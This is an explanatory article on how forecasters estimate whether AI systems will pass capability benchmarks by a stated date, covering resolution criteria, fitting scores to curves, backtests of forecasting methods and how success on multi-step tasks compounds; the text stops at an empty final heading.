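# Forecasting whether AI systems will pass or fail capability evaluations

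## What is a pass-or-fail forecast about an AI system?

A pass-or-fail forecast about an AI system is a probability that some system will reach a stated level on a test by a stated date. An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do under stated conditions. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that give different systems comparable scores. The threshold is the score or condition that separates a pass from a fail.

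A typical example is the Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* Metaculus is a website where anyone can post probabilities for future events and build a record of accuracy. FrontierMath is a benchmark of hundreds of original and very hard mathematics problems, which the research institute Epoch AI maintains. The question attracted 293 forecasters. No system scored above 85% before 2026, so the answer was No.

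### From ability to a yes-or-no answer

The outcome of such a forecast depends only indirectly on the system's ability, meaning how reliably it would succeed at tasks of a given kind. Nobody observes ability directly, so researchers estimate it. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, expresses ability as a time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human experts' working time, at which METR predicts that the system will succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and then fits an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of task length. The resulting estimate is imprecise. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, is 2.3 times the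 central estimate, even though METR had just enlarged its task set from 170 to 228. One of the researchers behind the measure wrote in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that many readers overstate its precision.

A score is one system's result on one occasion with one harness, which is the software, tools and budget the tester uses to run the model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes runs in which a model may write and execute Python code. The model must answer once it has used 660,000 tokens (fragments of text), and the run ends at 1,000,000. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. A tester can change the score by changing the budget or the tools, even if the model stays the same.

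Whether a system passes can also depend on how many attempts it gets. In late 2024, OpenAI reported that its model o3 had solved 71.7% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) did not count this score in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, a survey in which 421 people predicted the year's AI results, because o3 had taken the best of five attempts. Epoch AI's later review of the survey, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, still lists 71.7% as the prevailing score after OpenAI announced o3.

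Most questions concern the best reported score, the highest that any eligible system has reached by a given date. This score can be lower than what the best system could achieve, because somebody has to run the test and publish the result, and others have to notice it. Binksmith and colleagues told their respondents that the best score on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, was 35%, not knowing that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. On RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems, the score that settled the 2025 question came from testing Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven. Epoch AI thought it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have done better if anyone had tested them. The best reported score can also be too high, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the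 ability of the system that got it.

What finally settles a forecast is the answer under the resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how a question resolves. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. For Cybench, the rules in Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* allow a system up to ten tries per task, on the ground that human teams may usually submit more than once. They exclude any result that used more computing than a human's wages for the same work would buy. (Manifold is a prediction market that runs on play money.)

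Questions about the same benchmark can have different criteria, so a published result can settle one question and leave another open. The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* (2024) accepts any credible report, regardless of the harness or amount of computing used. Binksmith and colleagues marked o3's 24% on FrontierMath as unconfirmed because they could not tell how much it had cost. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts stay unclear and annuls it when events overturn an assumption behind it. Forecasters get no score in either case.

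### Kinds of threshold

The simplest threshold is a set score by a date, such as 85% on FrontierMath before 2026. The number is arbitrary, but anyone can check whether a system reached it.

Parity with human experts sounds less arbitrary but is harder to define. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding version, defining artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. No benchmark measures this, so the institute asked its panel how likely it was that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

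Where a human score exists, it matters who the humans were. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the human score of 72.4% comes from computer science students with basic software skills. Epoch AI first reported the best 2025 result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The correction changes that result from a clear fail to a pass by 0.2 points when the students' score is the threshold.

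Some forecasts concern success on a single named task. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky staked their reputations on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-level scores. A single task gives no other results to average, so the outcome of the forecast depends more on how the question is worded. Traders in the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* disputed how strictly to read its clauses about what had to happen "before the IMO".

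The threshold can also be a capability level, which is a level of dangerous ability that a company names in its safety policy as requiring stronger safeguards. Binksmith and colleagues asked whether OpenAI would report a system at "High" or above for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks by the end of 2025. In this case, OpenAI runs the tests, judges the result and sets the scale. OpenAI revised the scale in April 2025, and the organisers at first expected to resolve the question as Ambiguous, but it eventually resolved Yes.

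### Three questions about one path

A binary question has a yes-or-no answer, and a forecaster gives the probability of yes. The answer to a continuous question is a value in a range, such as a score or a date, and the forecaster gives a predictive distribution, which spreads probability across the possible values. On Metaculus, people draw this distribution by shaping one or more bell curves.

Forecasters have asked about FrontierMath in all these forms. Binksmith and colleagues asked what the best score would be by 31 December 2025. The Metaculus question above was whether a system would pass 85% by then. In a Manifold market, traders predict before what year a system will reach 85%. Each question is about a different aspect of the same uncertainty, how the best reported score will rise over time.

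The link is exact. Write M(t) for the best reported score by date t, and D for the date on which M first reaches the threshold X. A best reported score never falls, because a later and worse result does not erase an earlier and better one. If the score first reached X on or before date T, it is therefore still at least X at T. Conversely, if the score is at least X at T, it must have first reached X at T or earlier. The two events are the same event, so their probabilities are equal:

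P(M(T) ≥ X) = P(D ≤ T)

A table of invented probabilities illustrates this. Each cell gives the probability that the best reported score on a benchmark will be at least the column's score by the end of the row's year.

| By the end of | At least 50% | At least 70% | At least 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Year 2 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Year 3 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

Each cell is the answer to a binary question. A row describes the score at one date. For example, the chance that the best score at the end of year 1 lies between 70% and 85% is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30. A column describes when one score is first reached. The chance that a system first reaches 85% during year 2 is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. Probabilities must not rise from left to right or fall from top to bottom, or the forecaster's answers contradict each other.

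Real date forecasts convert to pass-or-fail forecasts in the same way. In August 2025, the 13 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will a score of 1.5 be first reached in RE-bench* (2025) had a median date of 31 March 2027, and the middle half of their combined distribution ran from 4 September 2026 to 22 October 2027. They therefore gave a 25% chance that a score of 1.5 would be reached by 4 September 2026, a 50% chance by 31 March 2027 and a 75% chance by 22 October 2027.

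Comparing answers to the two questions can also reveal assumptions that neither answer shows alone. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours, compared with an actual level of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Asked when the level would reach 8 hours, the median expert gave even odds of 2030 or earlier. The first forecast requires task length to double about every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours at some point in 2030 requires a doubling only every 29 to 39 months. Together, the answers imply a severe slowdown starting almost immediately. Some experts may expect one, but the median respondent may not be the same person on both questions, and people may not have compared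 their two answers.

### When the best score can fall

The equality holds only while the measurement method stays fixed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. Suppose the best published horizon was 10 hours and a correction before T cut it to 8. The date question, "Has anyone reported at least 9 hours by T?", would resolve Yes, but the score question, "Is the best figure at T at least 9 hours?", would resolve No. Only the resolution criteria determine which question the forecaster was answering.

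Revisions can also push scores up. In June 2026, after an audit found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, Epoch AI released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Scores rose across the board, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the main set. That is above the 85% threshold in the Manifold question, which traded at 35% in April 2026. The market's creator had ruled that only the original benchmark counts, even if Epoch AI adds new tiers or problems, but did not mention corrections, so traders were betting partly on how the creator would interpret the ruling.

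Careful question writers plan for the possibility that an evaluation will be replaced. The criteria for Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* allow a switch to a new METR task suite if it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty. Because a doubling time can fall and then rise again, the chance that it is under three months on 31 December is not the same as the chance that it has dropped below three months at some point by that day.

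### Direct and derived forecasts

A forecaster can arrive at a probability of passing directly or derive it from a prediction of the score. A direct forecast states or models the probability without first predicting the score, as when a trader on Manifold decides that 35% is too low and buys. A derived forecast starts with a probability distribution for the score and takes the share at or above the threshold. Suppose a forecaster predicts the score with a normal distribution that has a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points. A threshold of 85% is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the probability of passing is about 7%. If the threshold were 80%, the same distribution would give about 16%, and the forecaster wouldn't need to make a new judgement.

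Binary forecasts can also be converted into a forecast of a quantity, though an incomplete one. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* describes a 2024 tournament among AI forecasting programs that replaced questions about a quantity with sets of binary ones, such as whether US GDP growth would be above 2% and whether it would be above 4%. The difference between the two answers is the probability that growth falls between 2% and 4%, but they don't show how that probability is distributed within the range.

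Either kind of forecast can be well or badly calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about three in ten of the events given a 30% chance occur. A single outcome cannot test calibration, because a 30% forecast is compatible with both a pass and a fail. Calibrated forecasts also may not show which systems will pass. For example, someone who knows that 30% of such questions resolve Yes can be calibrated by answering 30% every time.

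### Who makes these forecasts, and for whom

Survey respondents make many of these pass-or-fail forecasts, and the results depend on who responds. Epoch AI describes the 421 people in the 2025 survey as fairly junior. The organisers recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute instead questions a standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public.

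Forecasting platforms combine input from their users. Metaculus takes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and Manifold uses the market price as the probability. Statistical modellers fit a curve to past scores and extend it.

AI systems now make forecasts too. In interim results from the 2024 tournament, Metaculus found no program that beat its professional forecasters by a statistically significant margin. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists a more recent comparison in which an AI system finished almost level with the median superforecaster. However, the questions had already been resolved, and the researchers acknowledged that some answers may have appeared in the system's search results.

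Metaculus runs tournaments with government agencies and nonprofit organisations that want forecasts to inform their decisions. Researchers use forecasts to test their own expectations. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the staff of the AI Futures Project, a group that studies the path to very advanced AI, record their predictions before the year begins and compare them with what happened. AI companies sometimes forecast their own results. For example, early in 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected its models to cross its "High" threshold for biological risk "in the near future".

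## How do forecasters turn past scores into a probability of passing?

A derived forecast needs a predictive distribution for the score. To build one from past results, a forecaster fits a curve to them, extends it to the date in question and assigns probabilities to scores around the projected value. The arithmetic is simple, but the forecast can change a lot depending on which data and curve the forecaster chooses and how they estimate the uncertainty.

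### Collecting the scores

Forecasters start with a list of past scores and the dates they appeared. Most questions are about the best reported score, so forecasters often keep only the scores that beat every earlier one. This leaves few data points, because only a handful of systems ever set a record on any one benchmark.

The points also come from different kinds of measurement. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), companies report most scores for leading models themselves, and independent checks follow weeks or months later. Testers also change their harnesses. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the institute upgraded its software and token limits for that benchmark in February 2026, and scores improved significantly when it retested key models. Combining the old and new results would make the upgrade look like progress in AI.

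A new version of a benchmark causes the same problem. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares the time horizons that METR measured for seven systems on both its older and newer task sets. When a horizon doubled on the older tasks, it grew about 2.3-fold on the newer ones. A forecaster can correct for this difference, but only roughly, because data from seven systems are compatible with almost no difference or a considerably larger one. Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his sample came from METR's programme. Results that share tasks and methods can share errors, so these 52 constrain a trend less than 52 independent results would.

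The forecaster must also choose what to plot the scores against. Most forecasts use release dates because these are public. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is an obvious alternative because larger training runs tend to produce better models, but companies often keep it secret. Costa found no public estimate for 19 of the 27 closed models (those not released for download) in his sample, including every closed model from 2026.

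### Choosing a curve

A percentage score cannot go below 0 or above 100, so a straight line through past scores is a poor guide over long periods. If the best score on a benchmark was 20% a year ago and is 50% now, a straight line predicts 80% in a year and 110% in two.

Forecasters usually fix this by converting each score p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and extending a straight line on that scale. A rise from 20% to 50% in one year is a rise in log-odds from −1.39 to 0. Another year at the same pace gives 1.39, which is again 80%, but a second gives 2.77, which is 94%. In percentages, the line is an S-shaped curve that climbs slowly at first, fastest at 50%, and slowly again near 100%.

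*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits three curves to the record scores on each benchmark: the S-curve above, a lopsided S-curve called a Gompertz curve, and a straight line. It then selects one using a statistic that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. With few record scores, this choice can be unreliable, and curves that fit the past scores similarly may give different forecasts.

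Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested the S-curve on thousands of models that anyone can download. For each amount of training compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models would not exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models under the boundary stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics problems the boundary kept moving up, so a curve fitted to earlier models put the limit too low. A more flexible curve did slightly worse than the S-curve on later models. These results are encouraging for the S-curve, but they only cover levels of compute that the earlier models had already covered, and forecasts of record scores usually have to go beyond the data.

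An S-curve also needs a ceiling, which isn't always 100%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, a score of 1 matches a reference solution by human experts, and better solutions score higher. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) treated the ceiling as unknown, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Their curve predicted that the best score would reach 1.5 sometime in 2026. Moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifted that date by about half a year.

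### From a curve to a probability

The extended curve gives one number for the date in question, and the forecaster has to turn it into a predictive distribution. Forecasters often use the bootstrap to estimate the part of the uncertainty that concerns the trend. They draw a new data set at random from the original points, allowing repeats, refit the curve, and do this thousands of times. The spread of the resulting predictions shows how much the forecast depends on which points happened to be in the data, but not what would happen if the pace of progress changed.

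Even if the trend is right, single results scatter around it. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* illustrates this with a different kind of prediction, using 34 models' scores on SWE-bench Verified to predict their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The two sets of scores are clearly related (correlation 0.72), and the fitted line is fairly precise, but the 95% interval for a single model's score extends 16 points either side of the line. A forecaster who allowed only for uncertainty about the line would be much too confident.

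If the two kinds of error are independent, their variances add. Standard deviations of 6.4 points for the trend and 4.8 points for single results then combine to give √(6.4² + 4.8²) = 8 points.

Suppose the forecast for the best reported score is a normal distribution with a mean of 66 and this standard deviation of 8, and the threshold is 70. The threshold is (70 − 66) / 8 = 0.5 standard deviations above the mean. About 31% of a normal distribution lies above that point, so the probability of passing is 0.31.

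This probability is sensitive to both the mean and the standard deviation. With a mean of 72 instead of 66, it would be 0.60, so two forecasters whose expected scores differ by less than one standard deviation can disagree about whether the system is more likely to pass or fail. With the original mean but a standard deviation of 4, the probability would be 0.16.

The normal curve is a simplification because it ignores the 100% limit on scores. This matters little in the example, since a similar forecast made in log-odds gives 0.30. But if the mean were 92, a normal curve with the same spread would put 16% of the probability on scores above 100%.

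The distribution can also include scores that are too low, because a best reported score cannot fall. If the current record is 60, the distribution in the example puts 23% of its probability on scores below 60, which are impossible. The forecaster can treat this 23% as the chance that nobody beats the record, which leaves the probability of passing at 0.31, or discard it and scale up the rest, which raises the probability to 0.40. The choice depends on whether the original distribution was meant to include the possibility of no new record.

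### Several chances to pass

Some forecasters start from individual systems instead of the record. Suppose five companies will each release a system before the deadline, each with a 20% chance of passing. If their results are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 67%.

In practice the results are likely to be correlated, because companies adopt each other's methods and their systems face the same tasks. If all five systems were certain to pass or fail together, the chance that at least one passes would be only 20%. For a case in between, suppose a new training method has a 50% chance of working, and each system's chance of passing is 35% if it works and 5% if it doesn't. Each system still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one passes is 56%.

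A trend fitted to record scores already reflects the number of past entrants. A forecaster who extends the trend and then adds a bonus for having five entrants counts their effect twice, unless the number of entrants is changing.

### Six methods compared

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of extrapolating scores. Two use an S-curve to predict the benchmark score directly from either release date or training compute. The other four use a straight line to predict a measure of general ability from release date or compute, then an S-curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score.

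The researchers tried two general measures. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. A model's rating rises when it wins and depends on which models it beats. The other measure was PC-1, the first principal component of a table of benchmark scores. This is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, and earlier work had found that it captures about 80%.

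To test the methods, Pimpale and colleagues took 38 models with published scores on six benchmarks and sorted them by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. This is called a backtest, because the method predicts past results using only earlier data. The table shows the typical error for record-setting models in percentage points, calculated as a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses.

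| General measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasting from release date through PC-1 worked best, followed by release date through Elo. Using an intermediate measure didn't always help, since forecasting from compute through Elo gave the largest error. These differences are based on very few record-setting models, and some test periods covered only two months, so the backtest is weak evidence for forecasts a year ahead.

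Much of the error seems to come from the last step. When the researchers supplied each model's actual PC-1 or Elo rating instead of predicting it, the typical error across all models was still 6.8 points with PC-1 and 8.0 points with Elo. Two models of similar general ability can score quite differently on the same benchmark.

Pimpale and colleagues used Elo ratings for their real forecasts because almost every leading public model had one. They fitted a line to the ratings of record-setting models by release date and extended it to January 2026. They then used an S-curve, fitted to all the available models, to convert the predicted rating into a score on each benchmark.

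The researchers made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, the effort a tester puts into getting the best performance out of a model. For the low-elicitation forecasts on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, they ran 17 models in one simple harness with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in this harness, but 62.2% in the best public harness, so the researchers added the best results from public leaderboards for the high-elicitation forecasts. For RE-Bench, they had only METR's scores for eight models, which METR had obtained with little elicitation.

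### How the forecasts turned out

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | Best reported score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The final column comes from Epoch AI's review of the 2025 survey. The high-elicitation forecasts were six points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low for Cybench. The RE-Bench score also exceeded its forecast by a wide margin, but that forecast assumed little elicitation and the score covered only five of the seven tasks.

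The low-elicitation forecasts should be compared with results from simple harnesses. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) reports a leaderboard on which every model gets only a command line and a basic loop for reasoning and acting. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, led it with 76.8%, and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* lists 77%. Neither harness is identical to the one Pimpale and colleagues used, but the 23-point gap between these scores and the forecast is too large to be explained by small differences between harnesses. The Cybench results are less clear. TakeoverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which equals the forecast, but other models scored much higher by the end of the year.

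Pimpale and colleagues also predicted dates, using 10,000 bootstrap samples to estimate the uncertainty. With high elicitation, they expected a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. This was close, as an April 2026 table in insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not made generally available, and 85% for the next model. With low elicitation, Pimpale and colleagues expected 90% only in January 2028, but by 1 September 2026 Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with Mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal harness.

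For Cybench, the expected date for reaching 90% was December 2026, with an interval from April 2026 to April 2029. *Cybench*, a web summary of Anthropic's own tests, gives average single-attempt success rates of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was available in February 2026. By those figures, a system passed 90% before the interval began. But AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) attributes Opus 4.6's near-perfect result to having 30 tries per task, and reports that Mythos Preview was the first to get a perfect score on a single try. Anthropic also ran only 35 of the 40 tasks. A perfect score on those 35 guarantees only 87.5% on the full set, so on a strict reading the question could remain open.

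The expected date for a score of 1 on RE-Bench was also December 2026, with a wide interval from August 2025 to May 2033. AI systems reached that score by the end of 2025, near the start of the interval.

Most of these forecasts were too low, mainly because nearly all the data came from models that improved through larger training runs. OpenAI's o1 had just introduced a different approach, in which models learn to use more computing to reason before they answer. The researchers had anticipated this problem, and Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a summary of the work, notes that some of the team already considered the estimates too conservative. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic also called the RE-Bench forecast too conservative and blamed its data.

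The low forecasts probably share this cause, so they are closer to one mistake than to several. But they still show the danger of treating a backtest error as the full uncertainty. A normal distribution centered on the 66% forecast for Cybench, with the backtest error of 9.5 points as its standard deviation, would have given only a 7% chance of a score of 80% or more.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

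A single benchmark can only track progress while scores are between its floor and its ceiling. There is no trend to extend while every model scores near zero, and the benchmark can't measure further progress once every model scores near the maximum.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by estimating the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on a common scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

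score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the S-curve that turns log-odds into a percentage. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α is larger for benchmarks whose tasks are all about equally hard, because scores on them rise more abruptly. Ho and colleagues found the values that best fit 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, to 0.

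In the invented example below, both benchmarks have a slope of 3, but the easy one has a difficulty of 1 and the hard one has a difficulty of 3.

| Model's capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 82% | 1% |
| 2.0 | 95% | 5% |
| 2.5 | 99% | 18% |
| 3.0 | 99.8% | 50% |

The steps from 1.5 to 2.0 and from 2.5 to 3.0 are equal on the common scale, but the first shows up mainly on the easy benchmark and the second almost entirely on the hard one. Someone who looked only at the hard benchmark would see almost no change and then a sudden leap. Models don't all need to take the same tests, as long as enough of them take several to link the tests on one scale. Ho and colleagues required scores on at least four benchmarks.

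They found that the capability of the leading models had risen by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. To forecast a benchmark score, a forecaster extends this trend and converts the result back into a score. If the leading model in the invented example is now at 2.5, the leading model in a year would be at 3.05 and would score 54% on the hard benchmark. The forecaster can then add uncertainty and compare the distribution with the threshold, as before. The common scale lets forecasters make predictions for a benchmark on which no model has yet scored well.

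The pace of improvement may still change. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the next year, probably because reasoning models arrived. They had deliberately picked the least favourable starting date. When they allowed the trend's slope to change once, it rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. In the invented example, the hard benchmark score would reach 39% after a year at the slower pace and 64% at the faster one, so a forecaster's choice of pace would determine whether a 50% threshold looked like a likely fail or a likely pass.

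A single number also doesn't capture everything a model can do. On SWE-bench Verified, the method predicted scores that were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for programming. They suggest that extending the benchmark's own trend may work better where such specialisation matters. They also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost all the available scores are near the floor. If so, forecasts will tend to be too low for these benchmarks, where a common scale is most needed.

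Forecasters also have reason to expect many serious entrants, because the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other on the scale, which is less than five months of progress at the estimated pace.

Epoch AI now publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic calculates its own version from a different set of benchmarks, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that their values are not directly comparable. A question about the index therefore has to specify which version it uses.

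### Estimating task length without timing people

METR's time horizons also put models on a common scale, which has the advantage of being measured in human working time. The drawback is that timing human experts on the tasks is slow and expensive. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala et al., 2026) estimates human completion times from how often AI models succeed at the tasks.

Liu and colleagues use a method similar to that of Ho and colleagues, but apply it to individual tasks. The probability that a model succeeds at a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Psychologists use the same formula to analyse exams. Liu and colleagues fitted it to a large table of passes and fails in which about half the cells were empty. When they deleted half of the remaining results, the estimated difficulties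 barely changed.

The fitted difficulties have no unit, so the researchers compared them with the human times that METR collected for its 170 tasks. Difficulty rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81, where 1 is a perfect fit). Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. This conversion let them estimate a human time for any task that enough models had tried, and a time horizon for any model.

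They checked the conversion on tasks outside METR's set. For Cybench, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and double the fastest human team's time. This check left out tasks that no model had solved, because a task that every model fails could be slightly or vastly too hard. The method therefore can't give estimates for the tasks that would matter most for forecasting future abilities. On SWE-bench Verified, where annotators had sorted tasks into broad ranges of time, the method's estimates matched the ranges better than guesses by Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2 based on the task descriptions.

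Liu and colleagues found that the leading models' 50% time horizon had reached roughly two hours and was doubling about every six months. At that pace, it would reach eight hours a year later, so the odds of meeting an eight-hour threshold at that date would be about even, before allowing for a change of pace.

They present the result as independent support for METR's original estimate of a doubling every seven months, but it is only partly independent. Although the passes and fails come from several benchmarks, the conversion from difficulty into hours relies on METR's timings. An error in those timings that grew with task length would distort both trends.

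### What judgement adds

A curve fitted to past scores is based only on those scores. People who forecast by judgement can also consider other evidence, and many start from such a curve.

One kind of evidence is a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. A forecaster who wants to know whether a benchmark score will rise by 20 points in a year can look at how much scores on other benchmarks rose. During 2025, the best score rose by about 9 points on SWE-bench Verified, 17 on FrontierMath, 37 on Cybench and 48 on OSWorld, counting from the highest scores reported or measured by the start of the year. Two of the four rose by at least 20 points, so a forecaster might start near 50%. But four cases are very few, and they differ a lot. Even in log-odds, which adjust for slower gains near the maximum score, the gain on OSWorld was four times the gain on SWE-bench Verified.

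Base rates can also mislead when the past cases are not similar enough to the one being forecast. Some respondents to the 2025 survey argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve, so they expected SWE-bench Verified to approach 90% within the year. The scenario *AI 2027* made an even more aggressive forecast of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score at that point was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

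Companies' incentives also matter, because a company can choose which benchmarks to work on and which results to publish. Several survey respondents expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified because companies optimise their models for it. Anthropic often puts this benchmark first in its model announcements. For Cybench, many respondents argued that companies might not report a high score, because it would suggest that a model could help attackers and would invite scrutiny. Epoch AI considers this argument one of two likely reasons why the median forecast was 20 points too low. The other is that some respondents based their forecasts on how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the existing trend.

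The third common adjustment is for a known ceiling. On RE-Bench, estimates of the best possible result on each task average 1.82, yet some respondents forecast higher scores, apparently without considering the limit. A supposed ceiling can also be wrong. In Epoch AI's runs of many models on SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, and separate analyses estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. Both figures made a score in the high nineties look unlikely, but Claude Opus 5 has since reached 97.0%. Either fewer problems were flawed than those analyses suggested, or models can get credit for flawed problems.

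Forecasters can combine a fitted curve with judgement, as Lifland and Jurkovic did for RE-Bench. Their curve reached a score of 1.5 in 2026, but they thought it rose slightly too fast because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025. Jurkovic's 80% interval for reaching that score ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Since they used the same data and curve, the four-year difference between their upper limits came from judgement alone.

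## Why can steady progress lead to sudden or disputed passes?

A forecaster can judge a system's ability correctly and still be wrong about whether it passes. One reason is that arithmetic can make the score on long tasks climb steeply while the underlying skills improve steadily.

### When every step must succeed

Suppose a task has ten steps, and a system fails the task if it gets any of them wrong. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰. Success rates of 90%, 95% and 99% per step then give about 35%, 60% and 90% on the whole task. A gain of nine percentage points per step therefore raises the success rate on the whole task by about 55 points.

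On longer tasks the rise comes later. The invented system below halves its error rate per step every year.

| Year | Success per step | Ten-step tasks | Fifty-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 4 | 98.75% | 88% | 53% |

If the threshold is 50% on the fifty-step tasks, the system passes in year 4, but its early scores give little sign of this. In year 1 it would more likely than not score zero on a benchmark of 100 such tasks. But someone who could measure success per step would see steady progress and could estimate when the system would pass.

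The steps in real tasks are rarely independent. Mistakes tend to cluster, because a system that misunderstands a task gets many steps wrong at once. In the extreme case, a system that gets every step right on 90% of tasks and every step wrong on the rest also has a 90% success rate per step, but it completes 90% of the tasks instead of the 35% the formula predicts. A system that notices and repairs its own mistakes will also complete more tasks than the formula predicts.

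ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a pattern of this kind on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Once a leading model had figured out how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a human. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even in games they solved. The formula explains why scores can jump, but it would give the wrong numbers for a test like this.

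### Are sudden abilities real?

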